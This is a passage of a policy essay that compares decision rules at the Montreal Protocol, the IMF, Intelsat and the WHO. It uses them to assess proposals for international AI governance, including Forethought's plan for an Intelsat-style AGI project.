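The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also lets groups of states block decisions. Its members have nevertheless eliminated almost all production of the chemicals they first set out to ban.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without asking every parliament to ratify the change. If they can't reach consensus, they can vote. The original rule required two-thirds of the votes cast, from countries that together used at least half of the chemicals in question, which gave rich countries great weight. In 1990 members replaced this with a double majority rule, which requires two-thirds of all votes cast, a majority among developing countries and a majority among the others. Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the 198 parties, so under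 a plain two-thirds rule they could have outvoted all the rich countries. Once adopted, a tighter limit binds even the members that voted against it. Adding a new group of chemicals requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The same balance applies to funding decisions. Rich countries pay into a Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries switch to safer chemicals. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee. If consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group, so neither group can approve spending without support from the other. If all seven developing countries and three developed countries vote for a project, they have the ten votes they need, but the project fails because only three of the seven developed countries support it. In practice, the committee has worked by consensus.

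The Protocol also relies on experts from industry. Its technology and economics panel includes academics, officials and employees of companies that make or use the chemicals, who know whether a substitute works in a real refrigerator or fire extinguisher. But the panel can only advise, and an application for an exemption does not succeed just because members fail to reject it. The companies also have competing interests, since a ban that hurts the maker of an old chemical helps a firm that sells a substitute, whereas the contractors at the Authority all want permission to mine.

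### Why the ozone treaty worked better

The double majority probably explains only a small part of the difference, because the Protocol's members have hardly needed to vote and the Authority has chambers too. The economics were much more favourable for the Protocol. Large chemical companies such as DuPont could make substitutes, and once limits looked likely, they preferred a worldwide ban to one that bound only American firms. Rich countries also had a direct interest in success, because a thinner ozone layer causes skin cancer everywhere.

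The treaty struggled where substitutes were poor. The United States was due to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, in 2005, but it obtained large exemptions for years because its farmers said they had no good alternative. Frontier AI looks more like methyl bromide than like the gas in old refrigerators, since a developer told to stop a training run has no equally profitable product to sell instead.

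The Protocol also required members to stop trading in the controlled chemicals with non-members. A country that refused to join therefore risked losing its suppliers and customers, while a developing country that joined could get help from the fund. The Authority has nothing comparable. Its members promise not to recognise mining rights acquired outside the Convention, but a company with an American licence could still sell its metal in the United States.

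A similar rule could cover AI chips. Members could agree to sell advanced chips and computing services only to countries that accept inspections, and use a jointly run fund to help poorer members obtain them. This might persuade a country that must import its chips to accept inspections, but it would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips.

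## The International Monetary Fund and votes weighted by money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that cannot pay for imports or service their foreign debts. It gives most of its votes to the states that contribute the most money, whereas the WTO, the IAEA, the OPCW and the Seabed Authority all give each state one vote. The United States and its European allies designed the IMF at the end of the Second World War, and it has 191 members.

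Each member must pay in a sum called its quota, which also guides how much it may borrow. The Fund counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDR), its own unit of account, and a member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDR of its quota. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, currently 1,452. Ethiopia's quota of 300.7 million SDR, for example, gives it 3,007 votes. The basic votes raise its total to 4,459, as Yaregal (2026) reports in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*. The United States has 831,394 votes out of about 5.04 million.

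| Member | Share of quotas | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4% | 16.5% |
| Japan | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| China | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Ethiopia | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| Marshall Islands | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Basic votes multiply the Marshall Islands' voting share by about thirty, but that share is still close to zero. In the 1940s basic votes made up about 11% of the total. Their number stayed fixed while quotas grew, so by 2008 they had shrunk to about 2%. A reform proposed by the IMF (2008) tripled the number of basic votes and protected their share of the total, which is now 5.5%.

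Governments negotiate quotas, guided by a formula from 2008. It combines a country's share of the world total on four measures:

Calculated share ∝ (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

As Forethought explains, GDP here is a blend of 60% output at market exchange rates and 40% output adjusted for local prices. Openness is the money that flows in and out for trade, income and transfers. Variability is how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows swing, a rough measure of its exposure to shocks. The exponent slightly favours small economies. It reduces the weight of a country with 20% of the total from 1,000 times that of a country with 0.02% to about 700 times.

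### Why 16.5% is a veto but not control

Most decisions, including loans, need a simple majority of the votes cast. Some financial decisions need 70% of all votes, and changes to quotas need 85%. Amending the Articles of Agreement, the Fund's treaty, needs 85% of the votes and three-fifths of the members, according to the IMF.

Even if the other 190 members all vote for an amendment, it fails, because they have only 83.5% of the votes. No other state can block an amendment alone. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original five members of the BRICS group of emerging economies, together have about 14.1%, just short of a veto. The five states that joined BRICS in 2024 and 2025 bring the total to almost 17%, but Iran and the United Arab Emirates would have to vote the same way.

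The United States has kept its veto despite a long fall in its share of the votes. The original Articles required only 80% of the votes for an amendment, and members raised this to 85% in 1978, as the US share was falling towards 20%. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) notes that the United States has chosen to let its share fall. This made room for new members and reduced what the United States had to pay.

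The same 16.5% gives the United States much less power over loans. If everyone votes, it needs allies with another 33.5% of the vote, and even all seven members of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, have only about 41% together.

To see the difference, suppose a simplified fund has one large member with 16 votes and twelve others with 7 each, for a total of 100. Under a simple majority, the large member needs five others to pass a proposal, and eight of the others can pass one without it. The table gives each member's voting power by the Banzhaf method, which counts how often a member's vote is essential.

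| | 51 votes needed | 85 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the large member | 24% | 11% |
| Power of each other member | 6% | 7% |
| Can the large member block alone? | No | Yes |
| Other members needed to block without it | 8 | 3 |

The large member's share of power falls just when it gains a veto because the other members become essential nearly as often as it is. At 85 votes, a proposal needs the large member and ten of the twelve others. The veto lets the large member block any change but doesn't help it pass one. The 85% rule therefore suits a state that likes the existing arrangements, which the United States helped to write.

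### The board and its customs

The Board of Governors, the plenary, normally meets once a year. It delegates most business to an Executive Board of 25 directors, who meet several times a week and work largely from papers that management and staff prepare, according to the IMF. The United States, Japan, China, Germany, France and the United Kingdom each have their own director. Most other members share a director in groups.

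The director of a group must cast all its votes the same way. If the director of a group with 4% of the votes supports a loan, the whole 4% counts in favour, even if some members object. Sharing also leaves some directors with very many countries to represent. According to *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020), by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the two institutions, two directors represented 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The region gained a third director in 2024, when the Board grew from 24 to 25 members.

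The directors seldom vote formally. They look for consensus, but everyone in the room knows how many votes each speaker has.

The Fund's head, the Managing Director, has always been a European, and the president of the World Bank, its sister institution, has always been a US citizen. By custom an American serves as the Fund's second-in-command, and a Chinese citizen has held a deputy post created in 2011. None of this is in the Articles, which let the Board choose the Managing Director by a simple majority. The custom lasts because the United States and the European states have nearly half the votes and have supported each other's candidates. In April 2026 the Fund's ministerial committee endorsed the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which call for an "open, inclusive, merit-based, and transparent" selection (IMF (2026)). Earlier promises of this kind have not led to a Managing Director from outside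 Europe.

### Twenty years of quota reform

China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but it has only 6.1% of the votes at the IMF. Members raised the quotas of China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey in 2006 and agreed a broader package in 2008. A larger reform in 2010 doubled total quotas and made China the third-largest member.

The 2010 reform needed American consent, which under US law requires the approval of Congress. The IMF's more than 180 members waited five years for Congress to approve this major reform. It did so in December 2015, and the reform took effect the following month.

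In December 2023 governors agreed to raise every quota by 50%. An equal increase leaves every member's share unchanged, so the United States would not lose any voting share. The increase still cannot start until members with 85% of quotas consent. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had done so, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not consented, and without it the others can reach only 82.6%. It still had not done so in April 2026, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026). In May the Executive Board moved the deadline again, to 15 November (IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026)). The Board needs only a simple majority to extend the deadline, so it can keep doing so indefinitely, but it cannot put the increase into effect.

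The delay has done little damage so far because some members also lend the Fund money. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Fund had enough resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). China supplies about 11% of the Fund's bilateral loans, but these loans bring no votes. Votes in the Fund therefore depend on only one kind of payment, which a member cannot increase without the others' agreement.

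Talks on redistributing votes are even slower. The Board missed a June 2025 target for proposing ways to realign quotas, according to a statement by developing countries, the G-24's *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2025). The Diriyah principles of 2026 include commitments to protect the poorest members and avoid excessive change in any one review. In September the BRICS finance ministers again asked for a stronger voice (Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026)). By October the Fund was exploring a new formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026).

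In *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, Nordquist and Christoph (2024) expect the next real opportunity for reform in 2028. They name American and Japanese reluctance to give China a larger role as an obstacle. The United States can also veto the reform, and a member's quota cannot change without its consent, so even a small European state can refuse a cut to its quota.

### Influence without a vote

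Its votes alone would give the United States only moderate influence over IMF loans. Political scientists have therefore looked for signs that countries friendly to it get better terms than their economic conditions would explain.

The Fund pays out its loans in stages and can suspend payment if a borrower breaks the conditions. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Stone (2004) applied statistical models to monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 and found that the Fund enforced its conditions less strictly for countries with powerful patrons. Stone measured patronage by American aid, membership of post-colonial organisations and voting in the UN. France and Britain appeared to protect their former colonies much as the United States protected countries to which it gave aid.

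In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone argues that a powerful state accepts formal rules that give it fewer votes than it might have the power to obtain, and in return the others let it override normal procedure when it cares strongly about a case. Weaker states tolerate this as long as it is rare. The Fund's 1995 loan to Mexico fits this account well. The United States wanted a rapid rescue for its neighbour, and the Fund approved almost $18 billion, its largest loan up to that time, although several European directors abstained in protest.

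Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland studied countries with temporary seats on the UN Security Council, whose votes are briefly valuable to the great powers. Their *Global Horse Trading* (2009) used data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that temporary members were more likely to be in an IMF programme, after allowing for economic and political conditions and for lasting differences between countries. Their *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) examined up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008 and found that Security Council members received about 30% fewer conditions on their loans.

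The Security Council studies provide stronger evidence than a comparison of America's friends with other borrowers, because the two groups may differ in many ways, such as the quality of their economic policies. A temporary seat lasts two years, a country cannot stand again immediately, and some regions fill their seats largely by rotation, so countries are unlikely to win seats because they are about to need a lenient loan.

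The studies still do not show who intervened. Several of the Fund's largest members care about votes in the Security Council, and the staff may soften a programme without being asked. A government with a seat might also bargain harder or feel more confident about applying. The number of conditions is an imperfect measure of how harsh a programme is, because one demand to cut pensions may be harsher than five for better statistics. An average over hundreds of loans also cannot prove that politics changed any particular one.

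But formal votes do not easily explain the pattern, because the veto does not apply to loans. A large member can speak to the staff before a proposal reaches the Board, and the United States is especially well placed to do so because the Fund is in Washington, a short walk from the US Treasury. The Articles require the headquarters to be in the country with the largest quota.

Countries besides the United States also use informal pressure. China had a small share of the World Bank's votes too, but the Congressional Research Service cites reports that Chinese officials pressed the Bank to improve China's rating in one of the Bank's main publications and blocked a report on state-owned companies.

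### The price of keeping large states in

The best argument for weighted votes is that the states with the money joined the Fund and stayed. Few governments would put tens of billions into a fund whose borrowers could outvote them. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Fund, whereas the United States never joined the Seabed Authority. Bessent criticised the Fund's priorities in October 2026 but said the United States remained committed to it.

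Weighting has been less successful at getting large members to pay on time, as the two stalled quota increases show. It also does not ensure compliance, and Forethought lists lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting, presumably because states with few votes feel less bound by the results. The Fund can partly make up for this by withholding the next instalment of a loan, but an AI inspectorate would have no similar leverage over a rich developer's home country.

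The main objection is that the founders' advantage becomes very hard to remove. Any charter favours those who wrote it to some extent, but at the Fund the state with the most to lose from a redistribution of votes can veto it. China responded partly by leading the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. China holds 26.4% of the votes there, and the bank's most important decisions need 75%, so China has the same kind of veto that it is subject to at the Fund. In 2023 the bank's communications director, a Canadian, resigned and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank. Canada then suspended its participation.

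### What an AI body could weight votes by

Weighting votes by money would be the easiest system to adopt, but it would be dangerous in a body with a small budget. If an AI inspectorate cost $200 million a year and sold votes in proportion to payments, a government could buy a majority for just over $100 million, far less than the largest AI companies spend on computing. The Fund avoids this by requiring an 85% vote to change quotas. An AI body could instead set each state's fee according to its national income and give no votes for voluntary payments.

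Weighting votes by computing capacity would give the most votes to the states whose cooperation matters most. But Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%. On those figures, the United States could win any simple-majority or two-thirds vote by itself. The system would also reward states for building the data centres that the body was meant to supervise. However, it would give governments a reason to declare their data centres, since hidden ones would earn no votes.

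Compressing the shares more than the Fund's exponent does would reduce the imbalance. Suppose the remaining 10% of compute belongs to ten countries with 1% each, and the treaty allocates votes by the square root of each country's share. The United States would then have 38% of the votes, China 17% and the other ten together 44%. Neither the United States nor China could pass anything alone, but together they would still have a majority. The treaty could stop the two from passing measures by themselves by also requiring the support of most member states, much as the Fund requires three-fifths of its members to approve an amendment.

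Weighting votes by population has the strongest democratic appeal, since everybody has a stake in how AI turns out. But India and China would each have about a sixth of the votes and the United States about 4%, so it is hard to imagine the United States joining.

Weighting votes by exposure to risk is attractive for a similar reason. A country with no AI industry may still lose jobs to AI or suffer cyberattacks, and weighting votes by compute would give it no say. The variability term in the IMF's formula is a small precedent. But economists can measure swings in trade from past data, while nobody has comparable data on catastrophes that have not happened, and each government would argue for the measure that made it look most vulnerable. Some dangers, such as losing control of a very powerful AI system, threaten every person roughly equally. This supports weighting votes by population, or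 a large block of basic votes, neither of which requires a separate index of risk.

Whichever measure the founders use to weight votes, they can prevent a single-state veto by capping each member's share. If a decision needs 85% of all votes, one member can block it only if it has more than 15%, so the cap could be no higher than 15%. Under a two-thirds rule, it could be as high as one-third. The United States and China might refuse to join under such a cap. The founders could then give them a veto over a few named decisions, such as new treaty obligations, but not over the budget, inspections or the distribution of votes.

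An AI treaty would also need a rule for adjusting votes as countries' relative power changes. China's economy outgrew its votes at the Fund over two decades, and the distribution of AI chips could shift much faster. The treaty could require voting shares to be recalculated from published data every two years, without a vote or the consent of the states whose shares fell. Those states could still threaten to leave, but they could not keep their old votes by refusing to ratify the new ones.

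## Intelsat and its proposed copy for advanced AI

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) built and ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. It gave members votes according to their investment, much as the IMF does, but adjusted their shares as their use of the satellites changed. The United States held 61% of the votes in 1964 and 19% of the investment by 1996. Forethought, a research group, has proposed that governments copy parts of Intelsat in a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

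### Why the United States wanted partners

In the early 1960s the United States had a large lead in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. It wanted partners for political reasons, according to Hadshar (2025) in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. A shared network that reached developing countries would be a success against the Soviet Union, which was ahead in the space race. The likely alternative, a private system run by the telephone company AT&T, would have served mainly rich countries.

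In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to build the network with other countries. Half of its shares went to telecommunications carriers and half to the public, and the President appointed three of its 15 directors.

The American government kept the talks small. It avoided the UN because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. It also insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance the Western Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. The two sides had a deal by August 1964, two years after Congress created Comsat.

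### The interim agreements

Each government signed one agreement, then either signed a second itself or chose a telecommunications company or agency to sign it. The signatories of the second agreement paid for the satellites, owned them jointly and cast the votes. Most were state bodies, such as the British Postmaster General, but a private company, Comsat, voted on behalf of the United States.

Each signatory had a quota, which set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. Negotiators estimated the quotas from telephone traffic and included long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Guam. The treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives Comsat 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Vatican City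 0.05%. (Hadshar's figure of 60.1% for the United States seems to be a slip.)

Ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, so Comsat could pass any of them alone once enough members were present. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, including the choice of satellite, the budget, large contracts and Comsat's own pay. The supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat, which held 61%, needed a total of 73.5%.

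The Europeans together had 30.5% of the votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%. If all the Europeans opposed Comsat, it could reach only 69.5% and would lose. But if the committee had not settled certain urgent matters within 60 days, such as a contract for the first satellites, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. Comsat could then win with the support of just Canada, Australia and Japan.

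The treaty also limited all later members to a combined 17% of the votes and reduced the original members' quotas in proportion. Comsat's share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6% (83% of 61.0%), which was still a majority. The Europeans' share would then have fallen to 25.3%, and Comsat could have got the extra 12.5 points it needed from the new members, without any European support. Admitting more countries could have made it easier for Comsat to win votes, even though it reduced Comsat's own share. In practice, according to Hadshar, the committee took most decisions unanimously.

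### The permanent agreement

The Europeans accepted these terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans expected a better deal later, and the United States tried to delay the new talks for as long as it could. The 1964 agreement set a target of 1 January 1970 for the new rules but kept the interim rules in force until the new ones were ready, which did not happen until February 1973.

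During the talks, members disagreed about whether votes should depend on use. Kuwait's delegation objected in the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) that this would let fewer than ten countries control more than two-thirds of the shares. The conference kept the link to use but made it harder for the largest users to dominate.

Under the permanent agreement (reproduced in United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981), each signatory's investment share matched its share of the total use of the satellites. Intelsat recalculated these shares regularly, without asking governments to ratify the changes. A signatory whose share fell lost votes but also had to supply less capital, so the loss hurt less than a cut in votes alone would have.

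The Board of Governors had about 20 members, each representing a signatory or group of signatories with a large enough share. Up to five more seats were open to regional groups of at least five small signatories, however little they had invested. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. If a member's use entitled it to 52% of the votes on a board of 25, the other 24 governors would split the extra 12 percentage points equally, half a point each.

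Governors tried to agree unanimously. If they could not, a decision of substance could pass in either of two ways:

- At least four governors voted for it and together held two-thirds of all the votes.
- All the governors except three voted for it, whatever their share of the votes.

The first rule stopped two or three very large users from running the organisation, and the second stopped one large user from blocking everyone else. With 40% of the votes, Comsat could always keep the others below two-thirds, but on a board of 25 any 22 governors could still outvote it, so it needed three other governors to block a decision. Under the IMF's 85% rule, the United States can block a decision alone.

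Governments also sat in an Assembly of Parties, where each state had one vote and substantive decisions needed two-thirds of those voting. The Assembly usually met every two years. It decided on amendments and confirmed the board's choice of Director General, but it could only make recommendations on general policy. The signatories had a separate annual meeting, also with one vote each. Small states therefore had equal votes mainly in the bodies that did not run the network.

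### How far American control fell

| Date | Comsat's share | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 61.0% of votes | Pass ordinary decisions and block any decision alone |
| Minimum under the interim rules | 50.6% of votes | The same |
| From 1973 | At most 40% of votes | Block a decision of substance only with three or more other governors |
| 1996 | 19% of investment | Block one only with three or more other governors who held about another 14% of the votes |
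| 2001, after privatisation | 21.8% of shares | Vote as the largest shareholder in a private company |

The 1996 row assumes that Comsat's votes matched its investment, as reported in *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996) by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Shares could also rise again. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reported an increase of about two percentage points in one year, based on use and investment.

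America's control came from its rockets as well as its votes. For years other Western countries needed American rockets to launch satellites, and from 1965 American policy prohibited launching communications satellites that competed with Intelsat. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. An AI body could have a similar problem if it divided votes fairly but depended on one country for its chips or data centres.

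### When owners are also managers and gatekeepers

Comsat was Intelsat's largest owner and its paid manager. It drafted the budgets, recommended which satellites to buy, chose contractors and signed the contracts. The governing committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, but it relied on Comsat's evaluation of the bids. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the other members signed the agreements.

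The 1964 rules required Comsat to buy the best equipment at the best price. If bids were about equal, it had to spread the work among members roughly according to their quotas, a rule that favoured American firms. Intelsat bought satellites from American manufacturers such as Hughes Aircraft, TRW and Ford Aerospace (COMARA, 2025). American companies were the leading satellite makers, so these purchases do not prove favouritism. The permanent agreement required Intelsat to settle ties in whatever way encouraged worldwide competition.

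Members took 15 years to replace Comsat as manager. The permanent agreement gave Comsat a contract for six more years and created an international staff under a Secretary General, who at first could observe Comsat's most important negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company. A Director General then took over with the power to supervise Comsat, whose management role ended in 1979. The slow handover gave the new staff time to learn the work, but it left Intelsat dependent on Comsat, its largest owner, for most of its first two decades.

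Signatories in other countries had a different conflict of interest. Many were telephone monopolies or government agencies. They owned Intelsat and sold its services to the public, and they also controlled which of its competitors could operate in their home markets. GAO cited an analysis that found large markups on these services, and the US Justice Department concluded that Intelsat dominated some markets partly because signatories excluded rivals. Private competitors also had to share their business plans with Intelsat to show that they would not cause it significant economic harm.

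Comsat replied that Intelsat also had duties that its competitors did not, such as serving the whole world without charging discriminatory prices. That was a fair defence of some of Intelsat's privileges, but it did little to justify letting signatories judge the competitors of a company they owned. An AI treaty would create the same problem if it let developers act as signatories and help decide who could train a frontier model.

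### How Intelsat became a private company

By the 1980s, many of the original reasons for a single global system no longer applied. The United States authorised private competitors in 1984, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic. Intelsat's managers and some signatories thought a treaty organisation made decisions too slowly to compete. Developing countries were the most reluctant to change Intelsat, because they feared losing basic services at reasonable prices.

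Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company. In March 2000 Congress set conditions for the change and tied the new company's American licences to them, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). The European Commission warned that the law might conflict with American trade commitments, but no formal dispute followed. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat moved nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda and gave its signatories shares in proportion to their investment. A small treaty organisation remained to check that the company kept serving poor countries and others that depended on it.

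Intelsat had already decided to privatise, so the United States did not force the change on it. But Congress was able to set terms, despite the cap on votes, because Intelsat needed access to the American market. Intelsat had 148 member states at the time, and Comsat owned only about a fifth of it.

### The plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a short draft treaty. The note is presented as a work in progress with tentative conclusions. It favors an international project over an American government project, a UN-led project or regulated private companies. The main aim is for one project to have enough of a lead to slow down when necessary, without giving any single country control of superintelligence.

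The plan would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan also makes essential chips, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

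| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10%, half split equally and half by population | Not clearly settled for non-members |
| Later members and investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's permission to train any other model with more than 10^27 calculations, and inspectors would check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Companies could buy shares but, unlike Comsat, could not vote.

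Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include choosing the developer, setting limits on the AI's values, releasing a model, admitting members and amending the treaty.

Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they accepted the limit on training and did not attack members. They would receive a share of the profits, access to some models, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with members. If every country qualified for the reserved equity, even India's portion would be less than 1%, which is too little for a board seat because those go to countries with more than 1% of the investment.

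### What a 52% share would allow

The United States could make every ordinary decision alone and block any major one. The plan's list of major decisions omits the budget and the limit above which members need permission to train, so the United States could set both by itself unless the final treaty added them to the list. Forethought defends the 52% share as politically feasible. The United States already leads in AI, and the most likely alternatives to the project would leave the country dominant without giving others any formal say.

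This answer is persuasive if the choice is between this project and an American monopoly. But the same note argues that the United States might accept the plan because it would still control "the vast majority of what happens". The concessions that make the plan easy for the United States to accept also limit the protection other countries would get in return for stopping their own frontier training.

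The protection therefore depends on whether the rule for major decisions counts all equity or only voting shares. If it counts all equity, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds, which is close to the margin that Comsat needed in 1964. The other founders together have 15. If only voting shares count, and companies buy 22% of the equity without votes while countries hold the other 78% with full voting rights, the United States has 52 of the 78 votes. That is exactly two-thirds, so it needs no other country's support.

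Something similar could happen on the first day, before anyone buys the 23% on sale. The issued equity would then total 77%, and the American share would be 67.5% of that. The separate requirement for six founders would still prevent the United States from acting alone. But the draft treaty in the appendix leaves it out, probably by oversight, and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The United States might then be able to amend the treaty without any other country's consent.

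The plan is named after Intelsat and mostly resembles its 1964 version, the one that favoured the United States most. If the plan adopted the permanent agreement's 40% cap, the United States would need allies even for ordinary decisions. If it also adopted the rule that all governors but three can pass a decision, the United States would lose its veto. The United States would find these terms harder to accept, but its allies are in a stronger position than in 1964. It did not need foreign technology for its satellites, whereas it now depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips. Hadshar expects this dependence to get the allies better terms, and perhaps to slow the negotiations.

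### Who would hold the model and the computers

Votes would matter little if the United States could take the finished AI. The plan tries to prevent this by dividing control of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. The project would keep half of its computing capacity in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founders would have access to "kill switches" that could shut down the data centres.

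These physical controls could protect other members better than a treaty clause, but they have weak points. A data centre needs working access to a model's weights to run it, so encrypting stored copies does not by itself protect a running copy. The United States would also have soldiers and police near half of the computers, and might disable the switches before anyone used them.

The plan does not settle whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If one founder could, New Zealand could stop a project that all the others wanted to continue, the same kind of single-member veto that has caused much trouble at the WTO. If several founders had to agree, they might agree too late. One compromise would let any founder pause the computers for a few days but require six to keep them off.

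### Renegotiating after AGI

Like Intelsat's first agreement, the draft treaty is meant to be temporary. Members would make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. An expert committee could decide whether a system counted as AGI, so control over that committee would affect when the five years began.

The Intelsat precedent is only partly reassuring here, because the United States gave up its majority after its technical lead had begun to shrink, as both sides had expected in 1964. Hadshar acknowledges that the country may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance in AI grows over time. A country that controlled the first AGI might need its partners less each year, and the draft would schedule the talks for that period.

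A safer treaty would specify what happens if the talks fail. For example, the American share of the votes could automatically fall to 40% on a fixed date unless members agreed on something else. The 1964 interim rules continued by default, so the member that benefited most from them had little reason to hurry.

### China, leaks and concentrated power

The plan leaves China out of the founding group on the assumption that the United States would refuse to include it. China could join later, but under rules it had not helped to write and in a project its main rival controlled. Forethought accepts that a project without China could lead to a race or a conflict. It argues that a smaller group can agree faster, and that access to AI products and a share of the profits would encourage outsiders to accept the limit on training.

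Intelsat's history only weakly supports that reply. The Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 launched a rival network, Intersputnik, which remained small. But the Soviet Union was well behind in communications satellites and mostly needed domestic links. China has its own frontier developers, so losing AI trade with members might lead it to invest more in them rather than stop. A coalition that includes China from the start would address this objection more directly, if the two governments could agree to one.

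Sharing the project among nine governments also gives spies more targets. Forethought concedes this and proposes very strong security. It notes that the Five Eyes countries already have arrangements for sharing secrets, but four of the nine proposed founding countries are not in that alliance. Nor would splitting up the weights stop a researcher from passing on a better training method, which a person can remember without copying the model.

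Intelsat shared technology openly, but an AGI project would need secrecy. Intelsat's members could use inventions from its contracts free of charge, which was one reason the Europeans joined. But American export controls made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. Hadshar suggests giving a few founders full access to the technology and later members much less. This would reduce leaks but leave most members unable to check what the founders told them.

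A single project would concentrate power even if no country controlled it. Forethought lists this among its main doubts, along with bureaucracy and the arrangement's novelty. It argues that democratic governments would demand checks on one another because each would fear losing power to the rest. That seems plausible during negotiations, when any government can still refuse to sign, but less certain later, because they would all have closed their own frontier projects.

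Intelsat's customers could eventually switch to other satellites and cables, which limited what its owners could charge. The AGI project would prohibit members from building their own alternative without its permission. Its contractor would also know far more about the AI than the board did, as Comsat did about the satellites. The board would need its own engineers, with full access to the system, before the first large training run began, because taking away companies' votes would not close this gap in knowledge.

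## The World Health Organization and money from outside

The IMF and Intelsat openly gave more votes to the states that paid more. The World Health Organization (WHO), which sets health standards and coordinates the response to epidemics, gives every member one vote in its plenary, the World Health Assembly. Its largest donors still shape much of its work by attaching conditions to their money.

WHO's revenue in 2025 was $3.1 billion. According to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* (2026), 83% of it came from voluntary contributions. Members' assessed contributions made up only about 13%. WHO sorts voluntary contributions into three kinds. Core contributions come with no conditions, thematic ones leave WHO some freedom within a broad area, and specified ones must go to a particular programme, place or activity by an agreed date. Donors gave $2.5 billion towards WHO's programmes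 in 2025, but only 8% of this was core or thematic. The Assembly could not redirect the other $2.3 billion, which was nearly three-quarters of all revenue.

Ten contributors supplied 57% of the funds for 2024–25. The largest funders include the Gates Foundation, the British government and Gavi, a partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, according to Third World Network. It adds that Britain's money is entirely flexible, meaning the WHO decides how to spend it, so the size of a donation is only a rough guide to a donor's control. Other foundations give smaller sums. In May 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation promised $57 million and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation $13 million (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2025).

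### Whether earmarking shifts priorities

Members approve a budget every two years, but WHO then has to raise most of the money. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) compares the budget members approved for its regular work with what it had raised or expected to raise by March 2025.

| Priority | Approved | Raised or expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to health care, including most programmes for single diseases | $1,966m | $2,120m | 108% |
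| Protection from health emergencies | $1,214m | $752m | 62% |
| Healthier living conditions | $438m | $337m | 77% |
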